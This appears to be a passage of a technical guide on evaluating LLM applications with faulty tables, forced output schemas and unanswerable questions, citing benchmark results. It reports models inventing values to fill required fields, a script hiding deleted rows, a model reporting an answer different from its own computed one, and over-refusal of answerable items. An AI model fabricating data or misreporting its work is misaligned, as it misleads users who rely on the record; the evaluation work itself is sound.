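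Filling the two gaps with the average also gives 500, so a user who sees only that number can't tell whether the gaps were filled. If she adds up the filled column, her total of 2,500 litres will include 1,000 that nobody measured. A better reply would be: "You used 500 litres a day on average over Monday, Wednesday and Friday. I converted Wednesday's figure from cubic metres. Tuesday is blank and Thursday's −1 can't be a real amount, so I left them out."

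Another column can change which conclusions the application can draw. If the spreadsheet also shows that the meter rose by 2,450 litres from Monday morning to Friday night, the five-day average is 490 litres. Tuesday and Thursday must add up to 950, but the split is unknown, and either could exceed Friday's 600. If the user asks which day she used the most water, the application should decline to name one and explain why.

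### What RADAR counts as correct

Gu, Zhang and colleagues built *RADAR*, a large test of this kind, at Google and released it in June 2025. It has 2,980 pairs of tables and questions from nine domains, including education, health and business. Programs expanded 53 questions about 27 public datasets into this set by adding faults and varying the tables from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and from 5 to 20 columns.

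For each clean table, a program written by experts makes a faulty version and a *recovered* version $T_r$, which shows the table after correct treatment of the fault. If $f$ is the calculation that question $Q$ calls for, the correct answer is

$$A = f(Q, T_r).$$

The model is given only the faulty version and has to return $A$. Each edit affects at least one cell and at most 10% of the rows. The experts made sure that calculating directly with the faulty table gives a wrong answer or an error.

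| Fault | Example | Correct handling |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | An empty body mass index beside a height and weight | Work out the value from other cells, or drop the row if that is impossible |
| Bad values | −1, 9999 or "TEST" | The same |
| Outliers | A $10,000 fare for a short taxi ride | The same |
| Inconsistent logic | A ride that ends before it starts | The same |
| Inconsistent formatting | "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and "weight = 22" | Convert the entries to one format |

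Under these rules, the answer for the water table without the meter readings is 500. A bare "500" would get full marks, because the score depends only on whether the final answer matches. Declining would always be wrong, since the prompt requires an answer.

The prompt also listed all five faults and told the models to recover flawed data where possible and otherwise discard the row. The scores therefore measure how well models handle faults they have been warned about. The scores probably exaggerate how often ordinary tables mislead models, because Gu and colleagues asked the experts for tasks that leading models would get wrong once the data were faulty.

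### Does running code help?

Gu and colleagues tested nine models, first without code and then with a Python tool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them, all versions from April or May 2025.

| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no code | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
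| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no code | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini, no code | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
| o4-mini, code | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

Each column covers only about 50 tables, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Without code, GPT-4.1 failed on most of the clean tables, so you can't tell much from its low scores on faulty ones about whether it noticed the faults. With code, it could do nearly all the calculations but still got most tables with missing data wrong.

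Code helped all three models with outliers, which a simple statistical check can find. It helped o4-mini much less with missing data, and Gemini much less with contradictions between cells. Those contradictions remained the hardest fault for all three models, and o4-mini's score fell by 59 points even though it had solved every clean table.

Code also made it easier to delete data than to recover it. With code, o4-mini got 67.6% of answers right when the correct treatment was to drop rows, but 44.8% when it had to work out a value from other cells. A model can delete every incomplete row with one standard command, without knowing what is wrong. But code also kept scores steady as the tables grew, while scores without it dropped almost to zero at 16,000 tokens.

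Two published transcripts show how a script can hide a fault. In one, a model had to find the average speed of a moving object. Its script turned unreadable entries into blanks, deleted those rows, removed speeds outside a standard range and returned "3.694". The model had disabled the lines that would have counted and printed the deleted rows. In the other, which Gu and colleagues count as a success, DeepSeek-V3 cleaned a column of film budgets by removing everything except digits and decimal points. In the water table, the same command would turn "0.48 m3" into 0.483 and −1 into 1, which no longer looks impossible.

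A model can also calculate the correct answer and then report a different one. In a third transcript, o4-mini's code produced the correct average of 52,786 nurses per state. The model then redid the sum without code and answered 51,738.

### Newer agents and unannounced faults

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents that can run code find many faults when a question mentions them, but rarely look for them otherwise. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) planted problems in tables of 1,000 rows and asked about them directly. One question asks which yes-or-no column marks some records for review. Six models with a Python tool answered 83.8% of these data-quality questions correctly, ranging from 77.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

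In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead asked ordinary questions about tables that no longer supported an answer. They removed a necessary column, blanked out the values, planted conflicting figures for the same fact or gave two different columns the same heading. This produced 1,205 unanswerable tasks. They tested eight models, each with access to Python and a command line. A model scored 1 for declining or asking for clarification and giving the right reason, 0.5 for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and 0 otherwise.

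The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.2 out of 100. Across all eight models, the average was 16.5 when information was missing and 0.5 when the table contained a conflict. Shi and colleagues found that once a model had a calculation that ran, it tended to continue without checking whether the data supported the calculation. In one of their two datasets, 74.8% of the failures they examined were unsupported answers that didn't mention a problem.

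A model that reported both conflicting figures could lose half the marks for giving concrete results. But that can't explain a score of 0.5 out of 100, because even half marks were very rare.

Models also made errors when faults were labelled. In tasks that were still answerable, Shi and colleagues added rows explicitly marked as not being observations. Of the twelve kinds of harmless edit they tried, this one overturned the most correct answers in every model. For the water table, a tester could add a row of 5,000 litres labelled "test entry, not a reading" and check that the average stays the same.

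*SleuthBench* and *TrustDABench* use different tables, models and scoring, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of asking about faults. A tester can measure it by giving an application the same faulty table twice, once with "Is anything wrong with these readings?" and once with "What is the average?" *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) tests models on RADAR tables with the errors already marked or repaired, which provides another useful comparison. If a model succeeds only after someone marks the faulty cell, it can probably handle the fault but didn't detect it.

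Some faults leave no evidence in the table for a model to notice. In *SARC-DQ*, a working paper, Besanson (2026) had four Claude models order stock using prices that were sometimes out of date. None of them flagged a data problem, and the weakest and strongest models both turned about 60% of the stale prices into significantly wrong orders. But the models saw only the prices, not how old they were, so the test doesn't measure their judgement. Two automatic checks also missed every silent change of unit and every plausible outlier. If Wednesday's 480 litres appeared as 127, the same amount in US gallons, nobody could spot the error from that column alone. A model's failure to flag a fault should count as a miss only if the supplied table contains evidence of the fault.

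### Repairs that come from memory

A model can also fill a cell with a value it learned in training. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by how much the table shows about the correct value. "0.48 m3" is *locally reversible*, because the cell contains the answer. If the meter total is given, the Tuesday and Thursday values are *constrained*, because they must add up to 950. Without the total, they are *underdetermined*, and any specific figure would be invented.

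Replacing familiar names with made-up ones can show whether a model is repairing a table from memory. In one test, some cells in a table of films gave a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year for 91% of the real films but only 18% of the same rows with invented titles. The ranges hadn't changed, and choosing the middle year would have been right for 167 of the 190 films. A test on well-known data can therefore greatly overstate how well an application will repair tables of a company's private records.

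Models can also damage correct cells by relying on memory. When the researchers assigned different directors to well-known films, commercial models changed 68–100% of those entries towards the real-world credits. Explicitly telling the models to rely on the table reduced this to 0–40%, depending on the model.

The answer key needs checking too. In another table from the study, which lists biomedical articles, a spreadsheet conversion had altered dates in the answer key. On that table, 94% of the repairs credited to one cleaning program reproduced the altered dates.

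An answer key may also list a value as correct when the data only make it likely. In *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026) blanked a cell in a column of emergency-call records where every other entry was 1. They counted 1 as the correct repair and marked Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong for entering "Unknown". The other entries make 1 likely but not certain, so "Unknown" seems at least as defensible. In another run, the same model deleted a whole call because its ZIP code was malformed, which would have made any count of calls too low. A second agent caught the deletion by comparing the data before and after the repair. The study was small and exploratory, but it shows why an application should keep the original table and a log of every change.

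### Scoring the disclosure

For each run, the tester should record the number the application returned, how it treated the faulty cells, and what it reported to the user. The treatment may be visible only in the code, so the test has to save both the code and the reply. The five amounts in the clean version of the water table are 420, 550, 480, 400 and 600.

| Version | Expected result | What the user should learn |
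|---|---|---|
| Clean | 490 | Nothing further |
| Wednesday reads "0.48 m3" | 490 | At most, a short note about the conversion |
| Tuesday is also blank, and Thursday is −1 | 500 | The average covers three days, and why |
| The same faults, with the meter total | 490 | The average comes from the meter, because two daily figures are unusable |
| The same faults without the meter total, and the user asks for the five-day total | 1,500 for three days, and no five-day total | Two days have no usable reading |

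An answer of just "490" in the fourth version is correct but still counts as a missed flag, because the householder wouldn't learn that two of her five readings had failed. Next week there may be no meter total to make up for missing readings.

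## Does the required output format change the result?

Suppose a letting agency uses an application to turn boiler inspection reports into database records, each with a result field that must be "pass" or "fail". On one report, the engineer left the result blank. If someone asks the model for the result in a chat, it can reply that the report doesn't give one. The database field doesn't allow that answer, so the model may enter "pass".

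Records like this are *structured output*, data in a fixed layout that another program can read. The developer describes the layout in a *schema*, usually for JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name, or key, with a value. A schema can require a field, set a minimum length for a list, or limit a field to a fixed set of values, called an *enum*, such as "pass" and "fail".

A required field doesn't have to contain information. OpenAI's structured output feature allowed no optional keys when it launched in August 2024, as Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*. But a field can accept null as well as its normal type, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*. Null is then an *escape value*, a permitted output that indicates missing information without breaking the format. An enum can include "insufficient evidence" for the same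 purpose.

### Showing a schema and enforcing it

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. The alternative is *constrained decoding*, which prevents the model from writing anything the schema forbids. A model writes one token at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the forbidden tokens and scales up the rest. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token $t$ in $A$ is

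$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}.$$

Suppose that when the model fills in the result field, it assigns a probability of 1.5% to "pass", 0.5% to "fail" and 98% to other words, such as "unknown". If the schema permits only "pass" and "fail", their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The record will probably read "pass", and it won't show that the model had assigned 98% to other words.

On its *Structured outputs* page, Anthropic promises valid JSON with the right types and all required fields, but that guarantee doesn't cover whether the values are true. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a deployed flight-search assistant whose search step never ran. When the user asked for flights from London to Rome under 10,800 points, the assistant returned two invented flights with plausible airlines and flight numbers. The output passed the format check, but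 the correct answer was a list of 27 flights, all at 7,500 points.

### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models, in three formats, how people had reacted to a social media post. The input included the post and its number of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, so the question was unanswerable.

- In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences.
- In a schema with escape values, it could enter "insufficient_evidence" in an enum and null elsewhere.
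- In a schema with required fields only, it had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative quote.

Any specific claim about the reaction counted as a fabrication, because the model was given no replies. A judge model scored the prose, and a program scored the JSON. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained a fabrication. Most cells are based on 40 trials.

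| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Six other open models | 82–100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, in none when the format included escape values, and in every trial when the format had only required fields. In one record, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that weren't in the input.

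Among the Claude models, Sonnet invented reactions about equally often in every format. Haiku did so in more than half of its prose answers, but when the format required fields, it wrote an explanation instead of a record in all 40 trials. Opus also broke the required format in 39 of 53 trials, and it invented reactions in about 7.

Usman argues that the form causes hallucination. But most of the open models fabricated nearly as often in prose, so the form can't explain much of their fabrication. The evidence for the claim comes mainly from GPT-5.5 and, to a lesser extent, Gemma 4 e4B. The high rates in prose may come from the question, since 12,400 likes could lead a model to guess at people's mood. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found no invented answers in 5,760 responses to questions about facts that the text never stated.

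The paper's claim that all nine open models ignore the escape values is too strong for Gemma 4 26B, whose fabrication rate fell from 88% in prose to 60% with escape values.

### Two measures and a hidden cost

Usman proposes two measures. The *Coerced Fabrication Rate* is the share of responses that state a concrete value for an unanswerable field when the schema has no escape value. The *Escape Utilization Rate* is one minus the fabrication rate when escape values are available. GPT-5.5 scores 100% on both, while Haiku scores 0% on the first and 42% on the second.

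Neither measure counts a response that breaks the format as a fabrication. Haiku therefore scored 0% on 40 responses that the next program couldn't read as records. The second measure would also credit a model with using the escape value if it ignored the schema and refused in prose. Usman reports format violations separately for this reason and calls the problem they cause the "refusal tax". A tester should do the same, because a model that fabricates nothing may still stop the pipeline.

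### Instructions and enforced decoding

Developers often try to prevent fabrication with an instruction. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. When the output format had only required fields, four of the models, including GPT-5.5, still fabricated every time. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by entering null everywhere, and Opus mostly avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, so the test could have missed smaller effects.

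In all these tests, the schema was only part of the prompt, so models could still refuse in prose. Usman therefore ran five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, under constrained decoding, which prevents this. The models fabricated in 98–100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. They never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

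Usman interprets this as models using the escape value selectively, only where it has no downside for them. Qwen2.5 7B accounts for nine of the 12 uses and Llama 3.1 8B for the other three, so that interpretation depends on two models. All five models had also fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so perhaps they didn't detect that the evidence was missing. The test didn't include GPT-5.5 or the Claude models. Constrained decoding would prevent Haiku from refusing in prose as it did, so its 0% is weak evidence of what it would do there.

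### Tickets from calls that nobody transcribed

A second experiment used 20 customer support tickets. Each had details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but had the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern as before, fabricating 0% of the time in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields only.

How often GPT-5.5 invented a value depended on the field. It invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 records, for example by inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented a quote, because the quote field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". It invented complaints in only three records, although the schema required a minimum number of them. The other 17 records don't fit Usman's rule, which groups such lists with enums as fields that leave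 no room for a disclaimer. A list can contain a disclaimer if its entries are free text rather than enum values.

None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. Sonnet, which had invented reactions to 90% of the posts, refused in prose all 20 times when the fields were required. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled every required field correctly, so the required fields alone didn't cause the refusals. A team can't assume that a model will behave the same way on one type of document as on another.

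### How far to trust the result

*PhantomFill* has one author and uses 40 trials in most cells and 20 for the tickets. That is enough to establish GPT-5.5's change from 2% to 100%, since the 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% and 91–100%. The results support general claims about models less well, because the items come from templates and cover only two kinds of document. All four commercial models also have newer versions now.

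Usman reached those four models through Codex and Claude Code, their makers' command-line tools for programmers, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these instructions would only make the effect look smaller, but they could just as well make it look larger, since the makers of a programming tool have good reason to tell the model to follow formats exactly. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) gives another reason to test a model through the interface the application will use.

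A more basic objection to the third format is that if the schema requires a sentiment and offers no escape value, every record that follows it contains a fabrication. The Coerced Fabrication Rate then measures how readily a model follows a schema that can't be satisfied honestly. The developer may be to blame for that, but such schemas exist, and the person who reads the record can't tell that the model had no alternative. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the schema's danger than about GPT-5.5's honesty.

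A response can also break the required format and still be readable by software. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software that expects such an object can send the ticket to a person, so this response is an example of the readable error at the bottom of the list of graceful responses. Under constrained decoding, the model can return this object only if the developer has included it in the schema. A participant in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, recommends giving the schema two alternative layouts, one for the data and one for an error.

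Model makers provide something similar for requests that a model declines on safety or policy grounds. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal field that software can detect. Anthropic sends a refusal as a successful response with its own stop reason, and warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss it. Neither mechanism is meant for a blank box on a boiler report, so the developer still has to design an error for that case.

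### Minimum counts on real documents

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested a related problem on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements. They asked eight open models to list items, such as the requests in an email, and varied the minimum number of entries the schema required. They published their analysis plan before the main experiment. When an email contained one request but the schema required at least three entries, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and "Thanks, Alan".

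The table gives the percentage of lists with too many entries. In the first column, the documents had fewer items than the minimum of three or five. In the second, the documents had no items and the minimum was one.

| Schema | Too few items | No items |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4 | 42.3 |
| Minimum enforced by decoding | 90.1 | 82.4 |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0 | 30.0 |

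Enforcing a format with no escape value makes padding almost inevitable. The drop from 82.4% to 30.0% shows that many open models will use an escape value, contrary to Usman's result. Most of Barali and Paudel's models were larger than Usman's, and their prompt told the models to use "N/A" for unavailable information. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, barely used the option, which agrees with Usman's result.

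Most of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, like the sign-off in the email. When the minimum was shown, about half of the extra entries would pass a check that they occur in the document. For the boiler report, a tester therefore also has to check that each listed fault is a fault, since "six radiators" could be an accurate quotation without being one.

Adding a line saying that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the share of true items left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. Sending short lists back with the validation error, as many software libraries do automatically, was much worse. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share of those lists with too many entries from 10.0% to 69.0%. Models missed the fewest true items under an enforced minimum, so it might suit a search for possible faults if a person will check every entry.

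### Null, omitted and invented values

If a schema permits missing values, the tester has to decide how to score them. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset extracted from research articles about a coating process, notes that an omitted key can mean either that the article lacked the information or that the model overlooked it.

Two benchmarks are called *ExtractBench*, and they handle missing values differently. The one that Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues released in February 2026 uses 35 documents and distinguishes between a present value, an explicit null and an omitted key. If the document contains a value but the model omits the key, the error is an omission. If the correct value is null but the model supplies a value, the error is a hallucination.

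Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, followed in July with 370 documents. They built their benchmark at LlamaIndex, whose own product came first. Their scoring treats an omitted key as null and gives credit for a correct null. Suppose the boiler record also has a field for the next inspection date, which the report leaves blank. The two rules would score one poor record as follows:

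| Field | Report | Record | February rule | July rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Correct | Correct |
| Engineer | P. Shah | Key omitted | Omission | Wrong |
| Pressure | 1.4 | Null | Omission, by the paper's general definition | Wrong |
| Result | Blank | "Pass" | Hallucination | Wrong |
| Next inspection | Blank | Key omitted | The paper doesn't spell this out | Correct |

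Under the July rule, two of the five fields are correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 40%. The February rule keeps different kinds of error separate, which matters more for a test of degraded inputs. Two records could each get four of the five fields right, with one inventing the "pass" and the other leaving out the pressure. Both would score 80% under the July rule, but the first could leave a tenant with a boiler that failed its inspection, while the second only means someone has to check the report again.

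The July rule gives credit for null, and a scorer that didn't would reward guessing. But the rule also treats null and an empty list as equivalent. In the fault field, an empty list should mean that the engineer found no faults, while null should mean that the list is missing. A test for the letting agency has to score these as different answers.

Ferguson and colleagues also compared schemas shown in the prompt with the model makers' structured output modes. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% with the prompt to 37% with the structured modes, even though those modes are designed to guarantee validity. Nearly all of the fall came from the schema for résumés, which every provider rejected as unsupported. Without the résumés, the number of valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77 out of 168. A team should therefore submit its schema to the provider before building tests around it.

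### Designing the schema and testing it

For the boiler reports, the evidence supports four changes to the schema:

| Part of the record | Original schema | Revised schema |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Pass" or "fail" | "Pass", "fail", "not stated" or "unreadable" |
| Pressure | A number | A number or null, with a separate field for the reason |
| Faults | A list with at least one entry | A list of any length, or null if that part of the report is missing |
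| Whole record | Always the same layout | The usual layout, or an error object with a reason |

All keys stay required, so an omitted key is always an error. The prompt should explain when to use each escape value. If a record fails validation, the software shouldn't send the model only the error message, since that may lead it to invent the missing values.

The tester then varies the report and the format separately:

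| Report | Format | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Result box says "pass" | Revised schema | "Pass" |
| Result box is blank | Prose | The report doesn't state a result |
| Result box is blank | Revised schema | "Not stated", with the other fields filled in |
| Result box is blank | Original schema | A readable error, if the system permits one |
| No faults found | Revised schema | An empty list of faults |
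| Page with faults is missing | Revised schema | Null for faults, with the reason |
| The file is a plumber's invoice | Revised schema | An error object |

If the application reports the blank result in prose and with the revised schema but enters "pass" with the original, the original schema caused the error. If it also invents a result in prose, a new schema probably won't be enough. If it reports the blank in prose but doesn't enter "not stated" in the revised schema, the developer should first try a clearer instruction and then another model. The report marked "pass" tests whether the model enters "not stated" too readily.

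These tests should use the same decoding settings as the finished application, because a schema that works when described in the prompt may fail when the decoder enforces it. They should also check the record after it is imported into the agency's database. If the import program accepts only "pass" and "fail" and converts every other value to "pass", the landlord will see that the boiler passed even when the model correctly entered "not stated".

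## How should the responses be scored?

Suppose a developer tests two applications, A and B, that answer customers' questions about appliance warranties. Each gets 100 clean items and 100 unanswerable ones, made by deleting the fact the question asks for. On the clean items, A gives 94 right answers and 4 wrong ones and refuses twice, while B gives 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones and refuses 18 times. On the unanswerable items, A invents an answer 60 times and B 15 times, always without a warning.

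A is more useful when the warranty contains the answer, and B is safer when it doesn't. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how harmful an error is compared with how useful a correct answer is, and estimate how many real questions are unanswerable.

### Four rates

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-flag rate | Missed flags ÷ items that call for a flag | 60% | 15% |
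| Over-refusal rate | Refusals of answerable items ÷ answerable items | 2% | 18% |
| Coverage | Items answered ÷ all items | 79% | 48.5% |
| Selective risk | Errors ÷ items answered | 40.5% | 17.5% |

An answer to an unanswerable item counts as an error even if it happens to be true, because the warranty doesn't support it. A's selective risk is therefore (4 + 60) ÷ 158. If the test set also has mildly degraded items that the application should answer, they belong with the clean items in the over-refusal calculation.

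*Coverage* (the share of items answered) and *selective risk* (the error rate among those answers) mean little separately. An application that answered only its easiest question would probably make no errors, but its coverage would be close to zero. If application A answers more items than application B and gives a confidence score with each answer, the developer can make A decline its least confident answers until it answers as many items as B, then compare their selective risks.

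### What should an error cost?

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions without documents. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

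Their remedy builds on an old idea, common in human exams, of taking points away for errors. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores $-L$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is $p - (1-p)L$. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, the tester sets $L = t/(1-t)$. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

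Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p - pt > t - pt$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.

An equivalent version gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. It ranks systems identically and is easier to explain, because if $t$ is 0.75, it is easy to see that a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

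With a penalty of $L$ per error, A scores $94 - 64L$ on the 200 warranty items and B scores $80 - 17L$. B scores higher when $47L > 14$, which means the penalty is more than about 0.30 of the credit for a correct answer. Almost any company would consider a wrong answer about a warranty worse than that, so B looks like the clear choice.

But half of the test items are unanswerable, and the share in real use is probably much smaller. If that share is $u$, the penalty at which B overtakes A is

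$$L^* = \frac{14(1-u)}{2(1-u) + 45u}.$$

The numerator is A's lead in correct answers, and the denominator is how many more errors A makes. The threshold is 2.0 if 10% of real questions are unanswerable and about 4.8 if only 2% are. Suppose a correct answer saves the staff 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 15, so $L$ is 3. On the test set, B scores 29 points and A scores −98. But if only 2% of real questions are unanswerable, A scores about 77 points per 100 questions and B about 72.

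The figure of 4.8 is also uncertain. At 2%, about two thirds of the difference in errors comes from the clean items, where A made 4 errors and B made 2. If B had also made 4 errors and refused two fewer items, the threshold would be about 15. A difference of two items could easily be due to chance, so a team whose real documents are mostly sound needs far more than 100 clean items to choose between A and B.

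Kalai and colleagues' rule gives no points for correctly abstaining. That seems too strict for a document application, because "the warranty sets no limit for the battery" is useful information. If a correct report of a gap earned a full point, B would win on the test set by 165 points to 134, even with no penalty. At 2%, the change would matter much less, lowering the threshold only from 4.8 to 4.5.

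Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They acknowledge that users rarely do this. A developer can put a threshold in the application's instructions, but both the test and the finished product should then include it. Otherwise the test measures a more cautious application than the one customers will use.

### Does the application know when it is likely to be wrong?

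The penalty rule works only if the model is calibrated, so that its estimate of $p$ matches how often it is right. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the application also needs confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Testers can check calibration without asking the model for a confidence number, by stating different confidence thresholds and observing when it abstains. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a co-author calls the goal "behavioral calibration". Kalai and colleagues ran this test on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, they all scored worse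 than the zero a program would get by always abstaining. These models date from 2025. They were answering from memory, and their confidence could be better or worse calibrated when they answer from a document.

### Partial answers

The categories of right, wrong and abstained don't fit many responses to degraded documents. A customer might ask how long her warranty covers the battery and the screen, and what a repair costs. The warranty gives 12 months for the battery, the period for the screen is illegible, and it doesn't mention a repair fee. Consider three responses:

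- X: "The battery is covered for 12 months and the screen for 24. The warranty doesn't mention a repair fee."
- Y: "I can't answer because parts of this warranty are unreadable."
- Z: "The battery is covered for 12 months. I can't read the period for the screen, and the warranty doesn't mention a repair fee."

Z is the best response, but a grader who gives each response a single grade would probably mark X as mostly right. X should be scored with a rubric that checks each claim separately.

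Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, use such rubrics for 100 questions that professionals wrote about documents from their own work. Each rubric is a list of yes/no criteria, including facts the response must contain and claims it must not make. For unanswerable questions, the rubric specifies what the abstention has to say. If an item has $K$ criteria and $g_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$, the rubric score is

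$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} g_j.$$

Under strict scoring, a response passes only if it meets every criterion. As of July 2026, the best of 17 models passed 30.7% of the time. This rate is a poor guide to performance on typical documents, because Garre and colleagues kept only questions on which at least two leading models had made a serious error.

Here is how the three warranty responses would do:

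| Criterion | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 12 months for the battery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reports that the screen's period is illegible | No | No | Yes |
| Doesn't state a period for the screen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports that the warranty mentions no repair fee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rubric score | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Penalty score with $L = 3$ | −2 | 0 | 1 |

X has a higher average than Y, even though X could lead the customer to pay for a screen repair she thinks is covered. The last row applies the penalty rule to each part of the question, so X gets 1 for the battery, −3 for the invented period and 0 for the fee. Y is unhelpful but harmless, and it scores higher than X under the penalty rule whenever $L$ is more than 1. A tester should therefore report unsupported claims separately from the rubric average.

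### Right answers with the wrong evidence

An application that gives a page or a quotation with its answer lets the user check that answer. But if the citation is wrong, she either wastes her time or trusts an answer she hasn't really verified. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' citations are wrong, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs that average 40.6 pages. Each model had to answer and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported each claim.

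An automated process hid one element at a time and counted it as crucial if a strong model could not answer the question without it. A fact that appears twice does not count as crucial under this test, because hiding either copy leaves the other. The process discarded questions with no crucial element.

*Strict Attributed Accuracy* (SAA) is the share of responses with both a good answer and good evidence. The answer passes if a judge model scores it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence passes if the judge scores its relevance at least 4, or if the cited boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements. A box matches an element if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. Accepting either test is sensible because a citation outside the official evidence may still support the answer.

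| Model | Answer score | SAA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at showing where its answers came from. Testers who looked only at answers would have ranked GPT-5.4 higher and missed Gemini's advantage.

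The answer score averages marks out of 5, so an answer with 3 marks adds to it but fails SAA. The gap between the columns therefore isn't the share of correct answers with wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues' breakdown of the failures is more useful. Between 34.8% and 51.7% of a model's failures were good answers that cited the wrong page or element, and only 1% to 5% came from badly drawn boxes. The remainder, around half, were wrong answers.

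Image quality also explains part of the difference between models. Most open models received shrunken page images because they couldn't process the full-size ones. When Ma and colleagues halved the pixel count for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. A blurry scan could therefore badly damage an application's citations with little visible effect on its answers.

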